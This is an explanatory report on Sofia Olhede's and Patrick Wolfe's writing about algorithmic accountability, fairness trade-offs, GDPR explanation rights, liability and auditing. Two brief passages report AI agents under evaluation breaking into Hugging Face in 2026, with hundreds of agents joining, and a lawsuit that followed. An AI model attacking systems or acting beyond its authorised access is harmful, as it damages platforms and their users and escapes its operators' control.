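# Sofia Olhede on algorithmic accountability, auditing and regulation

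## Who Sofia Olhede is and why she thinks modern algorithms are hard to check

Sofia Olhede (born 1977) is a British-Swedish mathematical statistician who works on networks, time series and spatial data. Between 2017 and 2019 she also wrote about how a society can check the decisions that algorithms make about people, and who should answer for those decisions. An algorithm is a set of instructions to follow exactly. The ones she wrote about turn data about a person into a prediction or a decision, for instance about a mortgage, parole or a job application.

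Olhede received her doctorate from Imperial College London in 2003 and taught there until 2007, when she became a full professor at University College London (UCL), according to EPFL's *Sofia Charlotta Olhede*. In 2015–16 she was UCL's liaison director at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's new national centre for data science. The biography on EPFL's course page *MATH 342* says she chaired the committee that drew up the institute's first scientific programme. She moved to EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, on 1 April 2019. EPFL's *Appointment of two Full Professors at SB* describes her as an expert on statistical inference whose methods have been used in oceanography, ecology, neuroscience and finance, and does not mention algorithms in public life.

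Her main writing on that subject dates from between the two posts, in her last years at UCL. She wrote most of it with Patrick Wolfe, a statistician with whom she had already published on networks. In *When algorithms go wrong, who is liable?*, Olhede and Wolfe (2017) wrote in the statistics magazine *Significance* that automated decisions were raising questions likely to change how people think about algorithms and the law. In *The AI Spring of 2018*, Olhede and Wolfe (2018) considered what the race between nations for dominance in artificial intelligence meant for statisticians. She also co-chaired a policy commission on technology and the law in this period, according to *Sofia Olhede*, a profile by the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales.

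### The 2017 meeting and the 2018 article

On 30–31 October 2017, Olhede and Wolfe held a discussion meeting at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, with the linguist Tony McEnery and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. Bobby Stuijfzand, a data scientist at the University of Bristol, described it in the Jean Golding Institute's *The Growing Ubiquity of Algorithms in Society*. The first day covered law, transparency and regulation, and much of it concerned black boxes, algorithms whose route from input to decision nobody can retrace. Stuijfzand gives the example of a self-driving car in a fatal accident. If nobody can tell why the car drove as it did, it is hard to say who is liable. The second day began with the benefits of algorithms, including a United Nations project that uses satellite images to find buildings and communities in disaster areas. The discussion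 then turned to health research, where analysts need sensitive data such as genomes and can often re-identify people even after their names have been removed.

The Royal Society's journal *Philosophical Transactions A* devoted an issue to the meeting the following year. Its introduction, *The growing ubiquity of algorithms in society* (Olhede and Wolfe, 2018), appeared on 6 August 2018 and is the main source for her views. It is a survey, and much of it summarises the issue's twelve other papers, whose topics range from legal liability and the meaning of privacy to social media bots in the Brexit campaign. The explanation of why algorithms have become hard to check is Olhede and Wolfe's own, though it draws on older work in their field, statistics.

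They open by complaining that public debate tends to swing between unrealistic expectations and fears that may be overblown. Existential fears, such as autonomous weapons going haywire, often dominate it, they write, at the expense of privacy and bias. They had recent cases in mind. A breach at the credit agency Equifax had affected nearly 150 million customers, data on more than 80 million Facebook users had allegedly reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and Britain's National Health Service had shared the records of 1.6 million patients.

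Olhede and Wolfe do not measure what the public was discussing, and the complaint fits badly with their closing section, where they write that initial attention had gone to bias, privacy and the economic dangers of automation. NeurIPS's *People and machines*, the notice of a 2016 conference session on the Royal Society's research into public opinion, partly supports the complaint. It says that media coverage of machine learning dwelt on accidents with autonomous machines and on lost jobs. Olhede and Wolfe made the remark in 2018, when harm from an AI system acting against its operators' wishes was largely hypothetical. Such harm is less hypothetical now. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

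### From designed experiments to predictive models

Algorithms are old. A cookbook recipe is one, and the word comes from the name of the ninth-century mathematician al-Khwarizmi. Specialists usually judge a numerical algorithm by how much computation and memory it needs as the input grows, and by what they can prove about its output. These criteria are enough for a routine that sorts a list of numbers, but not for an algorithm that has derived its rule from data. Olhede and Wolfe start with the data when they explain why.

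Data used to be scarce and expensive, so researchers planned its collection. In a trial, for example, they decide beforehand whom to measure and how, so that it is clear which population the sample represents. Much of today's data instead comes from phones, websites and sensors that record whatever people happen to do. According to the article, such data has proved extremely useful, but because it was not collected by design, it may not represent the people about whom an algorithm will later make decisions.

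The next step concerns what analysts do with the data, and here the article separates two ways of building a model. An explanatory model states how the data arose. In the simplest case the analyst supposes that an outcome *y* depends on a measured quantity *x* along a straight line, with some random variation *e* on top:

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *e*

The data determine *a* and *b*. Anyone can then check whether the size and sign of *b*, the change in *y* that goes with one more unit of *x*, make sense. They can also test whether the leftover variation behaves as the model assumes. A predictive model need not allow such checks. The analyst looks for a function *f*, however complicated, whose *f*(*x*) is close to *y* on cases the algorithm has not yet seen, and scores it by its error on those cases, for example by the average of (*y* − *f*(*x*))². The article says of this framework that, so long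 as the forecasts are good, "we do not care if our model is simple or informative".

For this division, Olhede and Wolfe cite a 2001 essay by the American statistician Leo Breiman, who argued for the predictive side. Breiman wanted statisticians to stop relying only on models of how data arise and to adopt a more varied set of tools. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021), a retrospective on the essay, observes that Breiman's call to use data to solve problems now sounds like the creed of data science, a field in which researchers from dozens of disciplines can claim a part. Olhede and Wolfe do not want to reverse this. They credit predictive models with the success of web search and product recommendation, and they note mathematical reasons to expect a simple model to forecast well. The two aims therefore need not conflict, but Olhede and Wolfe worry about the cases where they do.

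Those cases became common when complex models became practical. Any prediction method can in theory be made arbitrarily complex, but more complex methods need more data to determine their exact form. For a long time this kept neural networks, which relate inputs to outputs in relatively complex ways, from working well at scale. The article dates the change to the mid-2000s, when faster processors and, crucially, more data made this possible. (The papers it cites for the breakthroughs in speech recognition, image recognition and translation are from 2012 and 2014.) These algorithms solve well-defined tasks without necessarily producing a readable explanation of how.

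Part of the reason is mathematical. In classical approximation, which is linear, the analyst uses the data once and builds the forecast as a sum of basic pieces. A neural network commonly goes through the same data repeatedly, which makes its behaviour much harder to analyse. Such methods usually contain a very flexible model that nobody can write down as a simple mechanism. They are often called "model-free", which the article points out is, strictly speaking, wrong.

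Olhede and Wolfe are wary of insisting on simple models, even where people's lives are at stake. Scientists have long followed Occam's razor, the principle that one should choose the simplest of equally valid explanations. But they have found simple laws partly because they looked for them, and a system like the weather may not obey any. If the simple explanation cannot predict, preferring it means giving up predictions that a more complex model might make. Keeping track of more structure than a person can hold in mind is a basic use of computers.

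Giving up simplicity also has disadvantages, many of which affect unusual people. In a large population, some people have a combination of characteristics that nobody else in the data shares. Statisticians can guarantee very little about a forecast for such a person, and even less as the model becomes more complex. The article suggests that fairness might mean giving these people whatever the nearest group of ordinary cases would get, but it does not develop the idea.

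The last difficulty is the old confusion of correlation with cause. Most data about people come from observing how quantities vary together, rather than from changing one and seeing what happens to another. Suppose a lender finds that customers with a landline telephone repay their loans more often. The pattern may be good enough to forecast repayment, but installing a landline will not make anyone more likely to repay. A predictive model can use the pattern even if nobody knows what causes it. Olhede and Wolfe think this matters because people who want to control a system, not just forecast it, often need to know causes.

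### The font on the CV

In the article, Olhede and Wolfe bring these points together in a thought experiment. An algorithm makes hiring decisions from CVs, and its designers let it use the CV's font as an input. The font may improve the forecast, but most people would still be uneasy about a hiring decision based on it, because a typeface does not seem to carry information that an employer ought to use. Olhede and Wolfe then ask what follows if the choice of font is correlated with gender or ethnicity.

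Some detail that the article leaves out shows how the trap works. Suppose a firm's records show that applicants who used a certain font later got better ratings from their managers. This might be chance, or careful people might prefer that font. It's also possible that men pick it more often than women and that the managers rated men more generously. In that case the algorithm favours men without any data on applicants' sex, and it predicts the ratings well because they have the same bias. Low error on new cases from the same firm therefore can't show whether the font predicts ratings because careful people choose it or because men do.

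In an explanatory model, the font would appear as a term with a number attached, and somebody could object to it, but a neural network has no such term. Olhede and Wolfe conclude that if people do not understand which relationship an algorithm relies on, it becomes "nearly impossible" to tell when the algorithm has picked up something spurious or something it should not consider.

That is a little too strong for this example. Anyone who can run the algorithm could submit the same CV in two fonts and compare the results, without understanding how it works. The test would not show why the font had been useful, and finding that out would require the firm's records, including the sex or ethnicity of past applicants. A rejected applicant has access to neither the algorithm nor the records. The font is also an easy case because it is a single input that a suspicious person might think of. When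 a model uses hundreds of inputs, several of them together can stand in for sex even if none does so alone.

### What the GDPR gives the person affected

The law Olhede and Wolfe had in mind was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which came into force in May 2018, a few months before their article. Article 22, in Chapter III (*Rights of the data subject*), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Olhede and Wolfe remark that the exceptions make this right narrower than the general exemption from automated decisions it first appears to be. It does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented.

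Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation that controls the data must still at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A further paragraph restricts the use of especially sensitive data, which includes ethnic origin but not sex. The text does not specify how this restriction would apply to a font that merely stands in for ethnicity.

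It is less clear whether people can also demand an explanation. Olhede and Wolfe write that there must be human intervention on request "as well as an explanation", which goes further than Article 22 itself. The reference to an explanation comes from recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides how courts read the regulation but is not binding by itself. The recital's text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes a right to obtain an explanation of the decision and to challenge it. Olhede and Wolfe acknowledge that lawyers were arguing over this "right to an explanation" and that some found the phrase imprecise.

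Lawyers have also disagreed about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right, as PANELFIT's *Right not to be Subject to Automated Decision-Making* explains. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, read it as a general prohibition, which organisations must obey whether or not anyone complains. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave and others read it as a right that the person has to invoke. Under that second reading, Article 22 does not help an applicant who never learns that an algorithm rejected their CV.

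The rules have changed since 2018. Article 22 still applies in the EU, but Britain has replaced its own version with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The EU is now revising the GDPR too, and its member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

None of this removes the technical difficulty. Suppose the rejected applicant invokes the right and the firm asks a member of staff to review the case. A fresh reading of the CV has some value. But if the algorithm is a neural network, the reviewer may be no better able than the applicant to say what counted against the CV, in which case neither knows what to contest. The Jean Golding Institute quotes an unnamed speaker at the 2017 meeting who asked, "if something is not testable, can it be contestable?" Olhede and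 Wolfe left open whether the predictive framework can produce an explanation at all.

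## Fairness between people and the limits of transparency

A person who cannot contest an automated decision has to rely on the algorithm being fair. Olhede and Wolfe describe two ways data can make an algorithm unfair, and they reject the common assumption that enough data will eliminate bias.

Skewed sampling is one source of unfairness. Street Bump, a smartphone app, recorded bumps as people drove around Boston so that the city could find its potholes. It covered only the streets its users drove on, so its map reflected where smartphones were common as much as where the roads were bad. Olhede and Wolfe take the case from the researcher Kate Crawford and consider it unfair because the density of the data varied with wealth.

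Suppose that two districts have 100 potholes each, but one has three times as many drivers with the app. That district will send in about three times as many reports. After a year the city has many more reports than after a month, and the ratio is still three to one. Statisticians write the expected squared error of an average of *n* independent observations as

bias² + σ²/*n*

where σ² measures how much single observations vary. A larger *n* shrinks σ²/*n* towards zero and leaves bias² as it was. The city needs a different kind of data, such as a count of the drivers who have the app. Olhede and Wolfe also see promise in open data such as satellite images, which cover a district whether or not its residents own phones.

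Bias can also enter when the data are complete, because they record an unequal society. Olhede and Wolfe give the example of arrest rates, which may differ by race. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will make more arrests there for the same amount of crime, and an algorithm trained on even a complete record of those arrests learns to predict arrests rather than crimes. Olhede and R. Rodrigues, a co-author at UCL, made the general point in 2017 that "the algorithm can only work with the data it has." The Royal Statistical Society quoted the passage in *The use of algorithms in decision making*, its evidence to a parliamentary inquiry.

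More data helps when the only problem is that a group is small. Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute gave the same inquiry an example, recorded in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017). Suppose a bank lends only when it is, say, 98% sure of being repaid. If it has few records of people from an applicant's background, it may never be that sure, however reliable the applicant is.

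### Four kinds of fairness

Calling an algorithm biased requires an idea of what fair treatment would be. Olhede and Wolfe survey several such ideas and do not choose between them.

Procedural fairness means that the procedure is consistent from case to case. This definition draws on the work of the legal scholar Marion Oswald, but her own account includes more than consistency. In *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, Oswald (2018) bases procedural fairness on English administrative law, which also gives people a right to be heard and therefore to learn the "gist" of the case against them.

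Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, whom Olhede and Wolfe cite for this idea, made it precise in 2012 by requiring that the treatment of two people differ no more than the people themselves do on some agreed measure of distance. Agreeing on the measure is difficult. For example, two job applicants with the same grades may or may not count as similar if one of them worked nights to pay for college.

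Group fairness means that a person's group, such as their sex or ethnicity, should not determine how they are treated. In practice, it means comparing rates between groups, and there are many rates to choose from.

A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person had a different characteristic, such as a different sex. Changing only the entry for sex on a form is not enough to test this, because other entries, such as a career break, might also have differed if a female applicant had been a man. Working out which entries would have differed requires causal knowledge that a predictive model does not provide.

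### Why they conflict

Olhede and Wolfe remark that group fairness often fails, and cite a result by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova without setting it out. It came from a quarrel over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant in a US court is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. Within any group,

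FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people the tool labels high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool labels low risk, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it labels high risk.

The formula comes from counting. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly labels *Np*(1 − FNR) reoffenders as high risk. For each of them, it wrongly labels (1 − PPV)/PPV non-reoffenders as high risk. Dividing the number of these wrong labels by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate (FPR). If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different *p*, their FPRs must differ.

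The following numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from Chouldechova. PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 150 of 500 | 90 of 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

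If a high-risk label adds a year to a prison sentence, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve an average of 3.6 extra months, compared with about 1.5 in group B.

The designers could bring group A's rate down to group B's by requiring a higher score to label someone in group A high risk. But if PPV stayed at 0.7, the tool would miss 70% of group A's reoffenders instead of 30%. Two people with the same score would also get different labels because of their group, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent procedure or with treating similar people alike.

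In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and FNR were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. But the formula takes *p* as given. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, and the data count an arrest as reoffending, part of the difference in *p* results from bias.

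Researchers have since moved from showing that criteria conflict to measuring by how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive what they call a total unfairness budget. It applies to scores that are right on average, so that of all the people given a score of 0.2, 20% reoffend. For such scores, the weighted sum of the differences between the groups equals

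MSE × (A's share of reoffenders − A's share of non-reoffenders)

where MSE is the mean squared error of the score. In the invented example, a high-risk label amounts to a score of 0.7 and a low-risk label to 0.2, which makes the MSE 0.18. Group A contains 62.5% of the reoffenders and 41.7% of the non-reoffenders, so the budget is about 0.0375. A third of it comes from the higher scores of group A's non-reoffenders. The rest comes from the low-risk label, which is less reliable in group A, where 30% of the people who receive it reoffend, against about 13% in group B.

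An adjustment that leaves the MSE unchanged can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for another. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments, many proposed remedies mostly did this, and those that made predictions less accurate tended to increase the budget. Greater accuracy shrinks the budget, which is a good argument against treating fairness and accuracy as opposites. The argument is limited, however, because differences in opposite directions cancel in the sum, and because accuracy here means agreement with recorded outcomes, which may be biased.

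Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite checklist of criteria can certify an algorithm as fair. Each criterion compares the average of some quantity in the two groups, such as the share selected. If the groups' data differ at all, there is always another quantity whose averages differ, even when the groups reoffend at the same rate. There may be no reason to care about that quantity, so a well-chosen checklist can still be useful. They also show that approximate fairness is achievable, with a loss of predictive power that grows with the difference between the groups' rates.

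### When privacy makes bias harder to correct

Even when race or sex is deleted from the data to protect privacy or fairness, other data can stand in for it, as the font did on the CV. Louise Amoore, a geographer at Durham University, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee about American research on sentencing algorithms that had learned proxies for race, for example from postcodes, after race had been removed. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, rejects "fairness through unawareness" for the same reason.

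Olhede and Wolfe also write that without the sensitive information, "no correction for bias is possible". Nobody can work out the two false positive rates in the table without knowing who belongs to which group. But the claim is too strong if it means the organisation making the decisions must hold the information itself. A bank could leave ethnicity out of its own records while a trusted outside body kept it and reported the error rates. Someone would still have to hold the information, and the people it describes would have to accept that.

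Even with the attribute, small groups are hard to check. If a group contains 20 non-reoffenders, one wrong label moves its measured false positive rate by five percentage points. Ferrara finds that standard measures often flag noise in small groups as violations, and proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size. Olhede and Wolfe note that it may also be impossible to give everyone in a data set the same degree of privacy, and a person with an unusual combination of characteristics is easier to pick out.

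### How much explanation a decision needs

Olhede and Wolfe think accountability is hard to enforce without transparency, but that listing an algorithm's steps does not provide that transparency. They imagine an organisation explaining that "a ten layer neural network was trained" and that its performance was assessed by mean squared error. A rejected mortgage applicant could not tell from this whether income or postcode had counted against them. Even an expert would struggle to reconstruct the decision without the data behind it.

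Publishing much more information may not help. Police in Durham, in the north of England, built a tool called HART to help custody officers decide which offenders could join a programme that keeps them out of court. The force has been open about the method and the input data. But the tool has more than 4.2 million decision points, according to Oswald, who doubts that an "information dump" meets the needs of either the officer or the offender. Full disclosure also has drawbacks. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, lists the loss of privacy when data sets become public, the chance for people to game the system and the possible harm to companies' competitive position. De Laat favours full transparency for oversight bodies only.

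A useful explanation is therefore selective. Olhede and Wolfe adopt Oswald's standard that an explanation must be "adequate", meaning that it shows why the decision came out as it did. For a risk score, Oswald suggests telling people which factors counted most against them, early enough for them to respond.

Olhede and Wolfe think that how much explanation is adequate depends on what is at stake. For a minor decision, people may accept very good average performance without an explanation. Someone refused a mortgage or parole is probably owed more. The Royal Statistical Society took the same position in 2017. Olhede and Wolfe add that people trust engines and drugs without fully understanding them, but still expect them to meet standards of safety and reasonable performance.

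The comparison with drugs is helpful but limited, because a prisoner cannot refuse a parole decision as a patient can usually refuse a drug. Average performance can also hide who bears the errors. In the invented example, the tool wrongly labels 20% of non-reoffenders overall, but 30% in one group and 13% in the other. Olhede and Wolfe seem aware of the problem, since they suggest looking at the range of outcomes, for example by comparing the effects of the worst 10% of wrong decisions with those of the best 10% of right ones.

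The case for accepting an opaque algorithm also depends on it predicting better than a readable one. Olhede and Wolfe write that "more complex techniques often yield better performance". An older study of COMPAS gives reason to doubt this for parole. Sheldon Zhang, Robert Roberts and David Farabee followed 91,334 California parolees for up to two years and published the results in *Crime & Delinquency* in 2014. COMPAS had an AUC of 0.70 for rearrest for any crime, which means that it scored a parolee who was rearrested higher than one who was not about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worse on violent crime. A model using four facts from official records (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted just as well as COMPAS.

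That is one tool, tested on one population years ago, and the result does not count against neural networks in fields such as image recognition, where they plainly outperform simple models. COMPAS was also opaque for a different reason, since its developer kept its workings secret. But the result does show that an organisation should have to demonstrate a gain in accuracy before using it to justify opacity. The four-factor model is not fair just because it is readable. It uses gender, which is a protected attribute, and arrest counts, which may reflect police behaviour. Its advantage is that anyone can see these inputs and object to them.

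### Apparent transparency and the right to an explanation

Hetan Shah, then executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, put less faith in explanations. Olhede and Wolfe report that, in their journal issue, Shah warns against treating apparent transparency as a cure-all and proposes checking for differential impact, where some groups fare worse than others. In November 2017, he had told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that transparency was "a slightly slippery word". It could mean publishing source code, giving reasons, disclosing the training data, or showing what would have changed the decision, for instance whether a man would have got the job that a woman was refused.

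Weller gave the committee an example of how an explanation can mislead. A well-known online bookseller used to tell customers that it was recommending a book because they had liked another one, but Weller said the company chose that explanation to get them to buy.

Shah preferred regulators to monitor outcomes, which doesn't require looking inside the black box. This would reveal the gap between 30% and 13% however complex the algorithm was. But the regulator would need data on group membership and would have to say which rate should be equal across groups, since they cannot all be. Monitoring would also do little for a prisoner whose file contains a mistake. The abstract of Shah's paper, *Algorithmic accountability* (2018), still includes more transparency among the remedies.

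The dispute over whether the GDPR entitles people to an explanation began before the regulation came into force. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 of a "right to explanation" in the new regulation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that there were reasons to doubt both that the right legally existed and that it was feasible. The Royal Statistical Society cited both sides and urged Britain to develop the right anyway.

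The EU's Court of Justice has since settled part of the dispute. In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The ruling rests on Article 15, which gives people access to information about how an organisation uses their data. The court added that providing a complex formula is not enough. Olhede and Wolfe had made a similar point about the ten-layer network.

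An organisation can also explain its designers' choices without anyone having to decipher the algorithm. In August 2020 the British authorities withdrew grades that an algorithm had predicted for students whose exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Olhede commented in EPFL's *Special Issue on Algorithms and Ethics now available* that careful work was needed to turn principles into code and to communicate the trade-offs. For the risk tool in the example, the designers would have to say publicly that they had made the high-risk label equally reliable in both groups, and that as a result the false positive rate was more than twice as high in one group as in the other.

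## Auditing a decision and deciding who is liable

Suppose a bank's algorithm rejects a woman's mortgage application and she thinks the decision was a mistake. Even if the bank has explained how it designed the algorithm, she needs to find out who must answer her complaint, whether anything went wrong in her case, and who owes her compensation if it did.

Olhede and Wolfe discussed liability in *When algorithms go wrong, who is liable?*, a two-page column in the December 2017 issue of *Significance*. A statistician who recommended the column on the website UnHerd gave the example of a proprietary black box that decides whether a defendant goes home or to prison, without the defendant being able to find out how often it is wrong.

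The 2018 article discusses accountability at greater length, though much of its discussion of liability consists of questions. It is clearest on who must answer the complaint. If a decision is unfair, Olhede and Wolfe write, "some agent must be accountable", and their example is the institution that uses the algorithm. They take this principle from a 2017 statement by the US Public Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists. The Royal Statistical Society also supported the statement as a useful starting point for thinking about standards.

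Under the ACM principle, the woman can complain to the bank without knowing whether it wrote the algorithm or bought it. But the bank can be answerable for a decision without having done anything wrong, so someone also has to find out what happened. An opaque algorithm makes that difficult, which is why Olhede and Wolfe tie accountability to transparency.

### Working out what happened

In *How should we regulate artificial intelligence?*, published in the same journal issue, the legal scholar Chris Reed (2018) proposes relying on existing law, which already makes particular people and organisations responsible for harm. Reed argues that it is too early for a general system of AI regulation because nobody can foresee the risks. He would build on existing law step by step, adding new rules only where AI clearly creates risks that current law cannot deal with.

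For this to work, an algorithm's producers must be able to explain its decisions, but Reed thinks they can often do so afterwards, by analysing how the system operated. That is enough if the main aim is to compensate victims of wrong decisions. Explaining in advance how a system will decide is harder, and requiring it can rule out some technologies, such as neural networks. Reed would require advance explanations only where AI puts fundamental rights at risk or where society needs reassurance that the technology is safe. Olhede and Wolfe's summary leaves out this exception, which would presumably cover parole.

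They object that an analysis after the event may not find the deciding factor, because most algorithmic decisions draw on large volumes of data in which many attributes behave similarly and are hard to separate.

An invented case shows one way this can happen. The bank's algorithm gives an applicant one point for a high income and one for living in a postcode where few borrowers default, and it approves only people with both points. The woman has neither. If an investigator raises her income or changes her postcode in the file, but not both, the algorithm still refuses her. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the fault. On that test, neither her income nor her postcode caused the refusal.

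In that case the rule is at least readable. An algorithm that has learned its rule from records presents a further difficulty. Let *x* be an applicant's income and *z* the repayment record of the postcode, measured on the same scale, and suppose that *x* and *z* are equal for nearly everyone in the records. The scores

2*x*, 2*z* and *x* + *z*

then give nearly everyone the same result. The records cannot show which score is best, and the algorithm may settle on any of them. An investigator could invent an applicant with a high income and a bad postcode to see which score the algorithm uses. With a complex model, however, the answer for such an unusual person may be little more than an accident of training. It matters because a bank may refuse people for having a low income, whereas a postcode may stand in for ethnicity.

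Olhede and Wolfe suggest that such an analysis may need technical standards to avoid confounding, which means mixing up the effects of factors that vary together. They do not say what the standards would contain, but one sensible rule would be to change closely related inputs together. In the woman's case, this would show that income and postcode together determined the decision, but not that the postcode alone did.

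Some complaints can be settled without understanding the algorithm. If the woman's file contains a debt that isn't hers, the bank can delete the entry and rerun the version of the algorithm that made the decision, provided it has kept that version. If the algorithm now approves her, the false entry caused the refusal. The objection to Reed is strongest when the complaint is that the algorithm relied on something it should not have used.

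Lawyers disagree about whether existing law can deal with harm from AI. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst points out that negligence law usually adapts to a new technology as courts become familiar with its proper use. Selbst argues that this may not happen with AI unless legislation at least requires developers to build interpretable and transparent systems. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law and new technology, considers the common law flexible enough to deal with such harm, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*. That is close to Reed's view. But the taskforce also expects evidence and causation to be central to these disputes, which is where Olhede and Wolfe saw the difficulty.

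### The recipe and the ingredients

Even when everyone agrees that a decision was wrong, it may be unclear who caused the mistake. Olhede and Wolfe compare an algorithm to a recipe and data to its ingredients. A dish may taste bad because of a poor recipe or poor ingredients, and a sound algorithm can likewise produce a bad decision from poor data. The blame may therefore lie with whoever designed the algorithm or whoever supplied the data.

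The bank might have bought its algorithm from a software firm and the woman's credit history from a credit agency. If the agency attributed someone else's debt to her, the data was at fault. If the history was correct but the software treated a repaid debt as unpaid, the algorithm was at fault. The woman is refused either way. The bank is accountable to her, but it may want to recover the cost from the firm that made the mistake. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability for AI, with negligence applying where no contract allocates it. The bank can negotiate contracts with both firms, but the woman may not have one with either.

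The recipe comparison works less well for algorithms that learn. A cook has the recipe before buying the ingredients, but a predictive model gets its rule from data, so skewed training records distort the rule itself and the decisions about many later applicants that are based on it. The designer often chose those records, or could at least have examined them, so bad data excuses the designer less than the comparison suggests.

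Olhede and Wolfe's own example, Google Flu Trends, does not fit neatly either. It estimated the spread of flu from online searches, and its estimates later went badly wrong. The article mentions it under poor input data, as a case of not understanding how the thing being measured changes over time. But perfectly accurate search data would not have prevented the problem, because a rule fitted to earlier years stopped working. The person to ask about that is whoever kept using the rule without checking it, who may be neither the designer nor the data supplier.

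Olhede and Wolfe add that the supply of data may be interrupted. If the credit agency's service fails for a day, the bank can decide without credit histories and make more mistakes, or it can delay every decision. They ask how poor performance must be before a decision should be void, but they do not propose a threshold. The woman applied for a mortgage, so voiding the decision may suit her better than compensation.

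### Negligence and the choice of metric

A designer must also choose a metric, which defines good performance for the algorithm. The article's examples are good average performance, robustness (accepting a somewhat worse average to limit the worst outcomes) and computing time. In general, no algorithm is best on every metric. Olhede and Wolfe then ask "which design choices might make an algorithm designer liable for negligence?" and leave the question open.

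An example with numbers invented for this report shows why it is hard. Of 10,000 applicants, 9,000 belong to a majority and 1,000 to a minority. The designer can choose between two rules.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in the majority | 5% | 8% |
| Error rate in the minority | 25% | 8% |
| Wrong decisions in the majority | 450 | 720 |
| Wrong decisions in the minority | 250 | 80 |
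| All wrong decisions | 700 (7%) | 800 (8%) |

A designer who wants the lowest average error chooses rule A, and one who wants to protect the worst-off group chooses rule B. Switching from A to B means 170 fewer mistakes in the minority and 270 more in the majority. The switch reduces total harm only if a mistake about a minority applicant does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as one about a majority applicant.

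The average also gives small groups little protection. If the minority's share of applicants is *q*, rule A's overall error rate is

5% × (1 − *q*) + 25% × *q* = 5% + 20% × *q*

This is below rule B's 8% whenever *q* is less than 15%. If the minority were only 1% of applicants, a rule that misjudged all of them and 5% of the majority would still have an overall error rate of just under 6%.

To win a negligence case, a claimant must broadly show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, did not take reasonable care and thereby caused her harm. The designer of rule A can reply that the rule makes the fewest mistakes, but the claimant can point out that rule B was available and that comparing the groups would have revealed the 25%. Never making that comparison looks careless. If the designer made it and chose rule A anyway, the harm to the minority was foreseeable, and the case depends on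 whether the reasons for the choice were good enough. A mortgage applicant might fail even earlier, because English courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss.

Causation may be easier to show than the objection to Reed implies. Rule A is wrong about 250 minority applicants, and rule B is wrong about only 80. At least 170 of the 250, or 68%, would have received the right decision under rule B. Civil courts decide on what is more likely than not, so a minority applicant whom rule A got wrong can argue that the choice of rule caused the error, even if nobody can identify the deciding factor in her case. The argument may still fail because courts are often wary of purely statistical evidence about an individual.

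Foreseeability is also central to California's lawsuit against OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Olhede and Wolfe did not draw this comparison, and it has limits, because the designer of rule A could calculate the harm from error rates, whereas OpenAI would have had to anticipate what its agents would do.

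### What an auditor needs to see

An algorithmic audit is a structured check of how an algorithm behaves and whom it affects. A large part of it is examining many decisions together, because one applicant cannot discover an error rate of 25% from her own refusal.

Olhede and Wolfe ask for several things that an audit could include. They report Shah's call for standards in checking for bias, and think measures of statistical performance may be acceptable in some sectors. They also want standards for cleaning data. Almost every algorithm needs cleaned data, but the cleaning may lead to unfair decisions about people outside the mainstream. For example, an analyst who deletes incomplete records may remove most of the recent immigrants, who tend to have short credit histories. They do not say who should carry out audits, how often, with what access or with what consequences.

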